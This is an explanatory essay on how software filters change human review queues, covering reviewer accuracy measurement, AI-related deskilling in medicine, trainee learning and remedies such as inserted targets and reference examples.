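If three reviewers each have a hit rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, a case that two of them flag has a 64% chance of being a target at 3.2% prevalence, but only about a 25% chance at 0.6% prevalence.

The simplest models assume that reviewers' errors are independent given a case's true status. That assumption is weakest for hard cases, where several reviewers may misread the same shadow. The model then treats their shared mistake as evidence about the truth and lowers its skill estimate for the one reviewer who was right. It therefore favours reviewers who resemble the majority, just as a panel favours those who resemble its members.

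An organisation can score reviewers against more than one answer key and distrust any ranking that changes a lot between keys. But it is sometimes appropriate to score reviewers on how closely they match the panel. If a platform's policy team has the authority to decide what its harassment rule means, a moderator who disagrees with the team is applying the rule wrongly, even if her own standard is sensible.

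### Too few targets to measure individuals

Even with a perfect answer key, most queues contain too few targets to measure one reviewer's hit rate well. The 0.6% queue has 18 targets among 2,988 cases. A reviewer who reads every case and finds 14 of the targets has a hit rate of 78%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 91%. Narrowing the interval to about five points on either side would require about 265 targets, or roughly 44,000 cases from that queue. Her false-alarm rate is much easier to measure because she sees nearly 3,000 non-targets.

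Rankings are especially unreliable. If 20 reviewers all had a true hit rate of 78% and each saw 18 targets, the best would typically find 17 and the worst 11. A manager might reward the first and retrain the second, although they are equally good.

Comparing groups is easier than scoring one reviewer because the comparison can pool readings from many reviewers. *Development of a diagnostic test set to assess agreement in breast pathology* describes sets of 60 biopsy slides that three experts had each diagnosed independently before agreeing on a final diagnosis. The researchers calculated that 100 pathologists reading 60 slides each would give them a 90% chance of detecting, for example, an effect of the patients' age. That is 6,000 readings in total, whereas a score for one pathologist would rest on 60.

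### Designing a fair measurement

Items with known answers can supply enough targets for a useful measurement. They should come from every band of difficulty, including cases the filter would normally settle. Without those cases, the organisation has no accuracy figure for the easy bands and can't include them when it standardises. Cases with undisputed answers tend to be easy, so the set should also include some that a panel had to discuss, with separate results for these.

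Reviewers should not be able to tell which cases are tests. Evans and colleagues achieved this in a working breast clinic, but an old date or a missing earlier scan could reveal a test case. Inserted targets also raise prevalence, which could itself change reviewers' thresholds. Adding 60 test cases, half of them targets, raises prevalence from 3.2% to 4.1% in one example queue but from 0.6% to 1.6% in the other. Spreading the test cases over ten times as many ordinary cases would keep prevalence in the second queue to 0.7%, but the measurement would take ten times as long.

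The results should show hit and false-alarm rates separately, along with d′ and the criterion, so that nobody mistakes a reviewer who has become more cautious about flagging for one who has become worse at recognising targets.

Individual estimates also need shrinkage, which moves each person's figure towards the group average:

estimate = w × own figure + (1 − w) × group average

w = V / (V + S)

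V is the variance of the true differences between reviewers, and S is the sampling variance of this reviewer's figure. Suppose the group's average hit rate is 85% and true hit rates have a standard deviation of five points. For the reviewer who found 14 of 18 targets, w, the weight on her own hit rate, is about 0.26 and the estimate is 83%. If she had found 140 of 180, w would be about 0.78 and the estimate 79%. The same method works for d′ and the criterion, and it avoids an infinite d′ for a reviewer who happens to find every target. The disadvantage is that a poor reviewer will look nearly average until she has judged many items.

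To learn whether the filter has changed reviewers' judgement, the organisation should also have the same reviewers work on unfiltered cases in some sessions. It could make two equally difficult sets of known-answer items and, for each reviewer, randomly assign one set to each queue, so that nobody sees an item twice. The order of the sessions should also be random, and reviewers should have the same information and time per case in both queues. Differences in performance on the known-answer items would then probably come from the surrounding cases. The main drawback is that reviewers spend time on cases the software could have settled.

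### Does review improve on the software?

A filter that defers cases to people makes the overall results more accurate only if those people are more accurate than the software on the deferred cases:

change in overall accuracy = share of cases deferred × (reviewers' accuracy on them − software's accuracy on them)

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026) tested this in a simulation in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*. Their software predicts whether the Columbia River will be warm enough to harm salmon on a given day, and it was right on 92.7% of 1,208 test days. The system deferred 44% of the days to a simulated reviewer. The software alone was right on 93.05% of those deferred days. Overall accuracy rose to 93.6% with a reviewer who was right 95% of the time, but fell to 91.3% with one who was right 90% of the time.

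The software was slightly more accurate on the deferred days than overall, so those days were not especially hard for it. The system deferred so many because it treated a missed warm day as 100 times as bad as a review. In a queue of hard cases, both the software and the reviewers would probably be less accurate. The reviewer at the start of this section was right on 90% of her original mix of cases but only 70% of the hard ones. If the software were right on 75% of the hard cases, sending them to her would lower accuracy.

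Review can be worthwhile even when it lowers accuracy, if it prevents the most harmful mistakes. With a reviewer who was right only 70% of the time, the river system's total burden was equivalent to about 2.0 reviews a day, compared with about 2.6 without review. But making the software predict warm days more readily, with no review at all, reduced the burden to about 0.6.

The simulated reviewers were equally likely to be wrong on every deferred day, however ambiguous it was. Real reviewers probably make more mistakes on ambiguous cases, so an organisation that used their average accuracy in the formula could overestimate the benefit of review.

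## Training new reviewers when routine cases no longer arrive

Someone who starts work after an organisation installs a filter may never see most of the kinds of easy cases her colleagues learned from. Suppose a trainee reads for two hours a week, or about 100 hours a year. As in the earlier example, easy cases take 20 seconds and hard ones 70, 80% of incoming cases are easy, and the software settles 75 of every 80 easy ones. For simplicity, assume that every easy case is clearly normal.

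| Cases the trainee reads in a year | Clear normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Before the filter | 9,600 | 2,400 |
| After the filter, same hours | 1,200 | 4,800 |
| After the filter, same share of the clinic's cases | 600 | 2,400 |

A trainee who keeps her hours after the filter is introduced sees 88% fewer clear normal cases and twice as many hard ones. If the clinic cuts her hours along with everyone else's, she loses the easy cases and gets no extra practice on hard ones. Some filters remove every clear case. A trainee who reads 5,000 mammograms a year from the Norwegian programme would see about 2,770 with a score of 5 or below before the filter and none afterwards.

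Twice as many hard cases might sound like better training. Whether it is depends on what the easy ones were teaching her.

### What routine cases teach

Routine cases show a beginner how much normal cases can vary. *Interpretation difficulty of normal versus abnormal radiographs using a pediatric example* (Boutis, Cano and colleagues, 2016) reports 16,535 readings of 234 X-rays of children's ankles, mostly by medical students. Participants were right on 76% of the normal X-rays and 52% of the abnormal ones. But the two kinds overlapped a lot in difficulty, and some normal X-rays were among the hardest. Normal ankles were harder to recognise as normal when the child was younger or the ankle had an extra centre of bone growth, which a beginner might mistake for a fracture.

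Boutis and colleagues cite research suggesting that experts notice abnormalities partly by comparing an image with a mental picture of a normal one. Formal training may do little to build that picture, because teaching collections contain mostly abnormal images. A radiologist interviewed for *Social networks and expertise development for Australian breast radiologists* made the same complaint about academic teaching. If people learn normal variation mainly on the job, filtering out routine cases takes away their main way of learning it.

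*Image interpretation performance* tested about 23 radiography students when they applied and again when they graduated. Average accuracy rose by 16%, with a gain of 27% on normal images and only 5% on abnormal ones. The study was small, but it suggests that much of a beginner's progress is learning what is normal.

Routine cases also show the typical form of each category and give beginners practice in deciding quickly. In range-frequency theory, they are part of the range against which people judge other cases. Trainees may even learn from clear cases without feedback, because their own answers are probably right.

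### Learning without feedback

In *Mixed training at high and low accuracy levels leads to perceptual learning*, Liu, Lu and Dosher (2011) tested this last idea with 36 students, who judged which way a faint striped patch tilted in a noisy image. A computer kept adjusting the contrast so that people were right about 85% of the time on easy trials and 65% on hard ones. Each student practised for six days, with or without a beep after correct answers. The researchers measured learning by how much less contrast people needed at the end to be as accurate as before.

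| Practice | Feedback | Fall in contrast needed on hard trials |
|---|---|---|
| Hard trials only | No | 10.1% (not significant) |
| Hard and easy trials mixed | No | 32.2% |
| Hard trials only | Yes | 36.5% |
| Hard and easy trials mixed | Yes | 36.3% |

People who practised only on hard trials learned little unless they had feedback. Adding easy trials helped almost as much as adding feedback, but it did not improve performance on the hard trials for people who already had feedback.

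Liu and colleagues explain this with a model in which the learner uses her own answer as a teaching signal when she has no other. After each trial, the model strengthens the connections between the features it detected and the answer it gave. Over 100 easy trials, 85 of these adjustments are right and 15 are wrong, a surplus of 70. Over 100 hard trials, the surplus is only 30. What she learns from the easy trials then makes her more accurate on the hard ones.

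Each group had only six people, and other researchers have not always found the same result. *Spatial Frequency Tuning and Transfer of Perceptual Learning for Motion Coherence* reports reliable learning only with feedback, even though its trials ranged from easy to hard. It suggests that people must be able to tell which trials are easy so they know which of their answers to trust. *Mixture of easy trials enables transient and sustained perceptual improvements* describes another disagreement, over whether the benefit of easy trials lasts after those trials stop.

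If the finding holds for review work, a filtered queue without feedback is a poor place to learn. Clear normal cases show a trainee only what normal looks like, so the trainee also needs clear targets, which won't reach the queue if the software settles them too.

### Starting with easy examples

Psychologists have known since Pavlov's experiments with dogs that training on an easy distinction can help a learner make a harder one later, which they call the easy-to-hard effect. *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning* (Wisniewski, Radell and colleagues, 2017) compared gradual and constantly difficult training in the same people. Participants heard short bursts of rising tones and judged whether each was fast or slow, with feedback during training. For half of them, the low-pitched sounds started with large differences in speed that gradually shrank, while the high-pitched sounds were difficult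 throughout. The other half had the reverse. In a final test on the most difficult distinction, the 20 people analysed did better in the pitch range where training had started easy.

One explanation for the easy-to-hard effect is that an easy example shows people what to pay attention to. Wisniewski and colleagues describe an experiment by Ahissar and Hochstein in which seeing one easy display with a target and one without was enough to start learning, which rarely happened otherwise. In another, by Pashler and Mozer, the advantage of starting easy disappeared when the researchers told people which feature mattered. If this were the whole explanation, a supervisor could replace thousands of routine cases with a few good examples and a sentence about what to look for.

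The result with tones suggests that gradual practice does more than teach people which feature matters. Participants already knew that speed mattered, and it mattered equally in both pitch ranges, yet they benefited more in the range where they had practised on easy sounds. Gradual practice seems to change how people perceive particular kinds of example, so a trainee may need clear examples of each kind of case. For instance, practice on easy mammograms of fatty breasts might help her less with dense ones.

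### Idealised training sets

Hornsby and Love (2014), in *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, went further by training one group of people only on mammograms that earlier participants had found relatively unambiguous. A second group trained on a representative range. Both groups learned to classify the images as normal or tumorous, and the first group was more accurate when both were then tested on a range of images.

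Hornsby and Love attribute this to the limits of memory. People often decide by recalling a few similar cases, and ambiguous ones add noise. If 70% of mammograms with a certain appearance show a tumour, someone who always answers "tumour" for them is right 70% of the time. Someone who recalls one similar mammogram at random and copies its answer says "tumour" only 70% of the time, so she is right 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). If her training set left out the misleading 30%, she would always recall a tumour and be right 70% of the time.

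The drawback is that she would not know this appearance misleads in three cases out of ten. Hornsby and Love also found that people trained on easy images had trouble with images very unlike those they had seen. In *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, Roads, Xu and colleagues (2018) found that the benefit appeared on new images of easy and medium difficulty, but neither kind of training helped with hard ones. Since a filtered queue consists mostly of hard cases, reviewers who start with idealised training will need further training.

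### Does the order matter?

Roads and colleagues kept the training images the same and changed only their order. They first needed a measure of difficulty, so they asked 112 people online to pick out the most similar images from sets of skin lesions. From these choices they calculated:

ease = total similarity to other images of the same category / total similarity to all other images

A melanoma that looks mostly like other melanomas scores close to 1, and one that looks equally like melanomas and harmless lesions scores about 0.5. The easiest third of the training images averaged 0.72, and the hardest third averaged between 0.43 and 0.49.

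Sixty-two students without medical training then classified 96 lesions four times each, with feedback after every answer. Half started with the easy images and half with the hard ones. When both groups reached the medium images, the students who started with easy ones did clearly better. On a test with new images after training, both groups had improved, but their d′ did not differ significantly. Two weeks later, the 52 students who took the test again had forgotten some of what they had learned, but those who started with easy images had forgotten less about the easy and medium ones.

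With 31 students in each group, the experiment could reliably detect only a large difference. It also provides little evidence about trainees who see no easy cases, because both groups saw all the images. It does suggest that a clinic needn't worry much about the order of cases, provided that trainees see the easy ones at some point and find out whether they were right.

Some psychologists recommend starting with hard examples. Roads and colleagues cite work by Spiering and Ashby in which people learned to sort striped patches by a combination of stripe width and angle. Those who began with difficult patches learned faster and did better on new patches, perhaps because one-feature rules failed immediately. Trainees who start with easy cases can learn a shortcut, such as "dark and irregular means cancer", that they later have to unlearn.

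### Learning only from ambiguous cases

People can also learn from ambiguous medical images if someone tells them the answers. Research Outreach (2021) describes how the neuroscientist Jay Hegdé taught people without medical training to spot signs of cancer in mammograms by having them classify many labelled images with feedback. The images from healthy women were all ambiguous and had led to a recall, so participants never saw a clearly normal mammogram.

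The project's main article, *Deep learning can be used to train naïve, nonprofessional observers*, calls the project only a proof of principle. Some of the experiments were small, and all four people who dropped out had been performing below the required standard, so the method may not work for everyone. Learning to recognise some visual signs of cancer also falls far short of learning to read mammograms.

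How much people learn from hard cases seems to depend on feedback. People learned well when they found out the right answer each time, as in Hegdé's project and two of the groups in the experiment with striped patches, but learned little when they had only their own guesses. Filtered queues usually resemble the second situation, because few reviewers find out promptly whether they were right, and experts may disagree about the hardest cases.

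### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Medical Brief's *AI threat of 'de-skilling' for medical trainees* (2026) reports on a medical review that distinguishes deskilling, in which people lose a skill they had, from never-skilling, in which they fail to develop it. Bainbridge had raised both worries about industrial operators. Researchers can test for deskilling by comparing an experienced doctor's results with her earlier ones, but to test for never-skilling they need a second group of beginners who trained without the technology, because beginners have no earlier results.

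The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. AI can mark possible growths on the live video. In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before and the three months after the centres introduced it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards.

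A drop of six percentage points in a few months would be serious, but the doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI or not, and there was no comparison group, so seasonal changes or a different mix of patients could explain some of the decline. Even if AI was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive without it rather than less skilled, which would call for a different remedy.

A newer Norwegian trial did not find the same decline. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. The table shows how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

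| | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The less experienced doctors kept almost none of their improvement once the analysis accounted for which doctor had done each colonoscopy (odds ratio 1.03, 95% confidence interval 0.79 to 1.34). Without that adjustment, they appear to have kept more than half, partly because the three doctors with the lowest detection rates at the start did only 14 to 25 colonoscopies each in the last phase, which raised the group's average.

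Pedersen and colleagues conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost skill. For the experienced doctors, the results make a decline as large as the Polish one unlikely, though the two studies counted different growths. The result for the less experienced doctors is harder to interpret. If they were still learning, we might expect them to have improved in the roughly 17 months between the first and last phases. They may have already levelled off, since all of them had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial, or AI may have slowed their learning. The trial had no group that never used AI, so we can't tell which.

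AI-assisted colonoscopy also differs from a filter. The AI marks the video, but doctors still examine every patient, including the routine ones. These studies therefore test whether people come to depend on help, not what happens when the easy cases disappear.

### Trainees who start with AI

Studies of trainees have mostly measured their performance while using AI. In *Upskilling or deskilling* (Savardi et al., 2025), eight radiology residents scored the severity of 150 chest X-rays without AI, with AI on request, and with AI always present. A summary of the study reports that AI reduced errors and raised agreement between residents by 22%. This doesn't show what the residents would have learned over several years with or without AI.

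Results with AI may especially overstate how well beginners would do without it. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports a 2026 study by Schramm and colleagues in which 12 doctors diagnosed brain scans with help from a language model. The more experienced the doctors were, the less the model improved their accuracy. A department that checked only assisted results could therefore overlook a large gap in skill between its new and senior staff.

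The harm to beginners is still a hypothesis. In *AI in Medical Training and the Risk of Never-Skilling in Clinical Education*, Monnerat discusses a 2026 *Nature Medicine* article and notes that direct causal evidence from clinical trainees is lacking. Much may depend on how trainees use the software. A feature from JMIR, a medical publisher, quotes a specialist who sees skills decline when AI replaces mental effort and some signs of improvement when AI demands it. A filter neither replaces nor demands mental effort on the cases that reach the trainee, but it decides the rest before she can try them.

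### Minimum volumes

Breast screening programmes already require readers to keep in practice. England's programme asks them to read at least 5,000 cases a year, and American rules require 960 mammograms over two years. Evans (2019) found that specialists who read more mammograms a year were better at detecting abnormality in images taken up to three years before a cancer became visible, but this is only a correlation, and people who are good at the work may choose to do more of it.

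A filter makes such minimums harder to meet. A clinic with 50,000 readings a year can give ten people 5,000 each. If software removes 55% of the examinations, the remaining 22,500 readings are enough for only four. The clinic then has to employ fewer readers, share cases with other clinics or lower the minimum. Trainees also have to compete with senior readers for the remaining cases.

A minimum number of cases also doesn't guarantee variety. A trainee could read 5,000 filtered mammograms without seeing a clearly normal one, so a rule written for unfiltered work would need to count clear and difficult cases separately.

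### Archives and simulators

An archive of old cases can supply clear examples of every kind, with feedback that live work lacks. Screening programmes in Australia and New Zealand have used BREAST, an online collection of mammogram test sets, for training for more than a decade. *Look how far we have come* reports that 83% of the radiologists who used the sets regularly, and all of the trainees, got better at locating cancers. But regular users may have been more motivated than other readers, or may have improved through their ordinary work.

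The collection has to be large. In *How much practice is enough*, trainee paediatricians worked through the 234 ankle X-rays that Boutis and colleagues also used. Their learning had slowed but not stopped by the last case, when their hit rate was about 60%. *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* describes experiments in which novices looked for fractures in pelvic X-rays, and those who trained on more images did better on new ones. After several hundred trials, the best five novices reached about 90% accuracy, similar to qualified radiologists. But novices beat chance on this task before any training, so it was probably easier than most review work.

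Trainees also need continuing practice. Raat taught people over several sessions to judge from a brief overall impression whether a mammogram was abnormal, and found that they had not significantly retained the ability seven to ten days later. One week of archive cases before a trainee joins the queue is unlikely to replace years of routine work.

The right mix of cases is less clear. Boutis and colleagues recommend more normal images for beginners, but they cite an experiment in which trainees missed more fractures after practising on sets with a higher share of normal X-rays. The best sets in that experiment were 50% to 70% abnormal. A trainee could start with a balanced set to learn what normal and abnormal cases look like, then move to a set that matches the queue.

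Practice cases mainly take time. The trainee in the opening example would need about 47 extra hours a year to replace all 8,400 clear normal cases she loses, at 20 seconds each. That would add almost half to the time she spends on live work. A thousand cases would take less than six hours, and may be enough if learning slows as it did with the ankle X-rays. Someone also has to establish the right answers, protect the privacy of people in the records, and replace old cases when scanners or rules change. In content moderation, for example, a trainee could learn the wrong rule from a post that was acceptable under last year's policy.

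Simulators add the parts of the job that a set of images leaves out. A baggage trainee can practise at the speed of a real belt, and a trainee radiologist can read an old list in its original order, with earlier scans and the usual interruptions. Realistic simulators cost more to build. The training experiments described here used simpler tasks, so they don't show how much the extra realism helps.

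### Reserving routine live work

An organisation can also give trainees some of the cases that software has cleared. These are current, so they include any new kinds of normal case that have appeared since the archive was built. The trainee should decide before she sees the software's answer, which can then serve as immediate, though imperfect, feedback. In the Norwegian data, only about one in 3,700 cleared examinations came from a woman with a cancer found at screening.

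Reading a thousand cases a year that the software had cleared would take the trainee less than six hours. If she wrongly flagged 10% of them, a senior reader would have to check about 100, which would add perhaps two hours. The clinic would have to make sure her false alarms did not lead to unnecessary recalls, but it would get a human check on a sample of the software's decisions. At that rate, however, a trainee would see a cancer the software had missed only about once every four years, and might well not recognise it.

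Mixing these cases into her ordinary queue would be better than giving her a separate list. On a list where almost everything is normal, she could get nearly every answer right without looking, and would learn very little about telling a normal scan from a suspicious one.

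## Restoring base rates and reference examples

An organisation could mix cleared cases back into every reviewer's queue, not only a trainee's. But most experiments on remedies have added targets instead, because psychologists wanted to stop people from missing rare ones. Extra targets usually make people more willing to flag, which helps in some filtered queues and does harm in others.

### Bursts of common targets

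In 2007, Wolfe and colleagues had people search simulated baggage X-rays for guns and knives. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes the design. Participants judged 1,000 bags without feedback, and only 2% of these held a weapon. Between these bags, they judged ten bursts of 40 bags with feedback, and half of the bags in the bursts held a weapon. People missed no more weapons in the ordinary bags than in the bursts. They also raised more false alarms, and d′ stayed about the same, so the bursts had mainly lowered their criterion for reporting a weapon.

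Caruso and colleagues think this worked because feedback came only with the bursts, so people based their expectations on the bursts. Feedback on every case tends to make people more conservative when targets are rare. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals checking for rare fake IDs, also found no support for feedback as a remedy. An organisation that inserts targets should probably give feedback only on those targets.

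Whether a burst helps depends on the reviewer's threshold before it. The earlier reviewer with a d′ of 2 may still be using the threshold that suited the unfiltered stream when she reviews the 3.2% queue. A burst that moved her to the best threshold for this queue would add about 28 false alarms for each extra target she caught. That is worthwhile because, for her, a miss is as bad as 50 false alarms.

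Suppose the reviewer in the 0.6% queue already uses the best criterion, 0.6, and a burst lowers it to 0. She would catch about three more of the 18 targets but raise about 310 more false alarms, or about 92 per extra target, so the burst would have lowered her criterion too far. If filtering has left prevalence unchanged, a burst helps only reviewers who were too conservative to begin with.

A burst can also make people more conservative, as the blocks with few melanomas did in the skin-lesion study. A similar burst might help reviewers who flag too much because most of their cases are targets, as in the simulated ultrasound queue.

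It is unclear how often an organisation would have to repeat the bursts. Chen and Howe expected the effect to wear off within a few dozen cases, but Wolfe found it just as strong in the second half of the next 80 images as in the first. Neither result covers a full day's work.

The extra work is substantial. Wolfe and colleagues added 400 bags to a set of 1,000, and the same proportion would add about 1,230 cases to the 3.2% queue. At 70 seconds each, those cases would take about 24 hours to review.

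### Scattered probes

Mark Becker's team tested a less disruptive version in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. They had 102 students search for a T among Ls in sets of 250 displays, 10% of which contained a T. Each student completed one set unchanged and another with 50 extra displays and feedback. For about half the students, the extra displays formed a single block in the middle, and half of those displays contained a T. For the rest, all 50 contained a T and appeared at random points.

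Both versions improved detection on the ordinary displays by similar amounts, and false alarms stayed below 2.2%. But the students with scattered probes saw twice as many extra Ts as those with the block, so the experiment doesn't show that each probe was as effective as a target in the block.

The benefit also depended on which target the probes contained. In a second experiment, 160 students looked for either a T or an O. The more often a letter appeared in the probes, the more its hit rate improved. When all the probes contained the same letter, students got no better at finding the other letter.

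Eye tracking of 32 students suggested that probes helped mainly by changing where people looked first. With probes, the students looked first towards shapes resembling the more common probe, and their hit rate rose from 68% to 76%. On displays without a target, they looked at about the same number of letters before giving up as they did without probes. When they looked at a target, they failed to report it about as often as without probes. In the team's other experiments, probes made "absent" answers 0.1 to 0.2 seconds slower, so people may sometimes search for longer too.

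Probes improved detection of the more common probe letter even without feedback, but they improved detection of the other letter only with feedback. Feedback may have ensured that students noticed every probe, since they missed about 30% of probes without it.

These results make the choice of probes important for a filtered queue. Blatant violations are easy to find in an archive, but using them as probes could direct a moderator's attention to features that matter little once software has removed such posts. Better probes would resemble the unusual targets that remain, but an organisation may have few examples of those. The match need not be exact, since the guns and knives in the 2007 bursts were not the ones in the ordinary bags. Becker and colleagues suggest that varied weapons might improve detection of weapons in general, but they haven't tested this.

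Letters on a plain background are also easy to tell apart, which kept false alarms low. Chen and Howe tried inserted targets in a harder task and compared them with a second reader. In one arrangement, two people viewed every image and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person viewed each image, which left time for extra images with a fake target and feedback. The extra images raised prevalence from 4% to 44%. Participants knew about the fakes, because the researchers wanted a method clinics could use without deceiving their radiologists.

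Inserted targets seemed to raise the hit rate when the targets were letters, and there was weak evidence of a higher d′. When the targets were faint discs meant to look like tumours, the false-alarm rate nearly tripled, to about 20%, and d′ was no better than with a second reader. Each experiment had only 14 initial readers, but the ambiguous cases in a review queue resemble the discs more than the letters. Inserted targets also added work in the letter task, even with the same number of images. People took an average of 23 seconds to answer "absent" with inserted targets and 13.5 seconds without. Chen and Howe advised against a clinical trial.

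### Fictitious threats in airport X-rays

Many countries require airports to use a similar method, called threat image projection. The system adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real bag. When the officer reports the threat, the system immediately displays a message that it was fictitious. The method is used mainly to train and monitor officers. In the United States, an officer whose monthly score falls below a set standard must take remedial training.

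Inserted threats may also help officers find real ones. Becker and colleagues cite research in which detection improved at airports that had adopted the system, compared with airports that hadn't, and screeners said it made the work more engaging. But the two groups of airports may differ in other ways, and governments keep the performance data secret. Outsiders can't tell how much officers improve at finding real weapons, or how closely the inserted threats resemble real ones.

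The hold-luggage officer described earlier would see one real bomb in a century. If the system added a fictitious bomb to one in 100 of her images, she would see 1,000 fictitious bombs a year and behave as if bombs were far more common than they are. An airport may want this because a missed bomb is catastrophic and an unnecessary hand search is not. A moderation team has less reason to accept the extra false alarms, since each one may remove somebody's lawful post.

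### False feedback and motivation

Schwark and colleagues changed people's expectations more directly in 2012. In a letter search with rare targets, after 20% of the displays without a target, they falsely told participants that they had missed one. Participants then missed fewer real targets and raised more false alarms. Participants also won and lost points for their answers, so the false feedback may have worked partly through the points.

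Kunar and colleagues got the same result without points in the mammogram experiment described earlier, in which they told people they were missing too many cancers. The researchers then tried to prevent the extra false alarms by also giving people an exaggerated false-alarm rate of about 16.5%, compared with 5% for most people. But the 20 people who read both messages raised more false alarms than a group without feedback and did not miss significantly fewer cancers.

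False feedback shifts the criterion and probably also the quitting threshold, since people took longer to answer "absent". It could correct reviewers who are too conservative after prevalence has risen. Where prevalence has fallen, it risks overshooting, just as a burst does. The organisation would also find it hard to decide how far to misstate reviewers' error rates, because Kunar and colleagues did not test how people respond to figures far from their true rates.

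I think the ethical objections are decisive in ordinary workplaces. Researchers can tell participants the truth after an hour, but an employer would have to keep up the deception for as long as it wanted the effect. Healthy women might have biopsies because a radiologist believed an invented miss rate. Reviewers who discovered the deception would have good reason to distrust genuine results, including their scores on known-answer items. Threat image projection avoids most of these problems because officers know that some threats are fictitious, though not which ones.

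Honest appeals had mixed results in the same series of experiments. Signing a pledge to search carefully reduced misses and raised d′ in a letter search but had no effect in a mammogram search. In another experiment, 20 people read a passage about the harm that wrong diagnoses cause, and 20 read a neutral one. The first group missed fewer cancers without significantly more false alarms, but their criterion became more liberal, so a larger experiment might find a significant increase in false alarms. The passage takes only a minute or two to read, but it may help working radiologists less because they already know why cancers matter.

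Rewards can also help. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets than when all targets earned the same. When prevalence and reward conflicted, prevalence had the stronger effect. A workplace bonus for hits would need a penalty for false alarms, or reviewers could earn it by flagging everything.

### Asking for the most suspicious item

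Searchers can stop early only if they are allowed to answer "absent". *Eliminating the Low-Prevalence Effect in Visual Search With a Remarkably Simple Strategy* (Taylor, Hilchey and colleagues, 2022) tested instructions that removed this option by asking people to pick the item most similar to the target in every display, whether or not the target was there. In three experiments with 125 adults in total, people showed a strong low-prevalence effect under the usual instructions and no detectable effect under the new ones.

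The drawback is that people select something in every case, so in the 3.2% queue nearly 97% of the selections would be harmless, and somebody would still have to decide which to act on. Gillies and Kosovicheva added that decision in *Reducing The Low Prevalence Effect*, where people clicked on the most T-like object and then said whether it was a T. According to Becker and colleagues, the low-prevalence effect returned in the yes-or-no answers.

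The new question therefore seems to help people find a possible target but not decide whether it is one. It might suit X-rays or cluttered images where reviewers stop searching too soon, whether or not prevalence has changed. It offers little for a single insult, or for a circuit board on which a machine has already marked the spot to check. Reviewers could instead rate how suspicious the selected item looks, and the organisation could choose the cutoff afterwards. But range-frequency theory suggests that the ratings would also depend on the other cases in the queue.

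### Remedies designed for filtered queues

Five other remedies address the mix of cases more directly. None of the studies behind them compared reviewers on a software-filtered queue with and without the remedy, so the evidence for each comes from other settings. The table shows the extra work each remedy would add to the 3.2% queue, whose 3,068 cases would take about 60 hours to review at an assumed 70 seconds each.

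| Remedy | Extra work | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Returning easy cases until they make up 10% of the queue | 1.9 hours | Training experiments; one factory-style system without a comparison |
| Showing reference examples, at 2 seconds a case | 1.7 hours | Experiments on how nearby cases change judgement |
| Stating the base rate | Almost none | Laboratory searches and inspection tasks |
| Mixing two queues | None, if both need review anyway | Searches for two kinds of target |
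| Adding a second reader | 60 hours | Laboratory searches and breast screening |

**Returning easy cases.** If s is the share of the final queue that should be easy and the original queue is entirely hard, then:

extra cases = s / (1 − s) × original number of cases

extra time = s / (1 − s) × (time per easy case / time per hard case) × original time

To make easy cases 10% of the queue, the organisation adds one for every nine hard cases. That is 11% more cases, but only 3.2% more review time if easy cases take 20 seconds and hard ones 70. With the German reading times of 16 seconds for easy cases and 30 for hard ones, the increase in time is 5.9%.

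Returning a random sample of all the cases the software settled moves prevalence only slightly back towards its original level. It falls from 3.2% to 2.9% in the first queue and rises from 0.6% to 0.7% in the second. If the filter has left prevalence at 1%, the sample doesn't change it, but reviewers do get some clear examples back.

The organisation could instead restore the original 1% prevalence in the second queue by returning 12 of the blatant targets. But these might draw reviewers' attention to the wrong features, and in content moderation they would add to the disturbing material that rotation and blurring are meant to make bearable.

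The effect on judgement may also be modest. In the earlier example, a mammogram more suspicious than 80% of the full stream was more suspicious than only a third of the filtered queue. Returning enough easy cases to make up 10% of the queue raises that share to only 40%. The returned cases do, however, restore the full range from plainly normal to highly suspicious, which the theory also treats as important.

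Returned cases might also stop reviewers from confirming everything the software sends, as the developers of the particle-detector system hoped. Reviewing the returned cases also tests the software. In the 3.2% queue, the 341 returned cases would have about a 10% chance of including one of the two targets the software wrongly cleared. Reviewers should not know which cases are returned, or they may skim those cases.

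Moderators could see each new post beside a clearly acceptable post, a clear violation and one or two borderline cases with agreed decisions. These examples would change the standard moderators compare the post with, without changing how common violations are in the queue. They should therefore suit any queue in which clear examples have disappeared, even if the base rate is unchanged.

Range-frequency theory predicts that a reference example would only partly reverse the shift in ratings. In the example with nine posts, the moderator rated the severity-4 post 0.45 in the full list and 0.62 after software deleted the two worst posts. If a reference example reminded her how bad posts can get, but did not count as one of the posts she had read, her rating would fall to 0.53. That reverses about half of the increase, but she would still remove the post.

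Borderline examples may help reviewers more, because they show where the rule's boundary lies. Whoever sets the rule has to agree to them, and the organisation has to replace them when the rule changes. A fixed set could also make reviewers overlook violations that look nothing like the examples.

Telling reviewers the base rate is easy, but in the experiments described earlier, announcements helped with inspection tasks and barely changed errors in baggage searches. Small differences in wording can also matter. Wolfe describes an experiment by Cox and colleagues in which every display contained at least one target. People who were told there were "up to two" made more errors than people who were told there were "one or two", because "up to two" allowed for none.

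A prevalence notice is most useful when prevalence has risen and reviewers still expect the old rate. When prevalence has fallen, an accurate notice could increase misses. When it hasn't changed, a notice may correct a false belief that the software sends mostly targets, or that the two answers should be about equally common.

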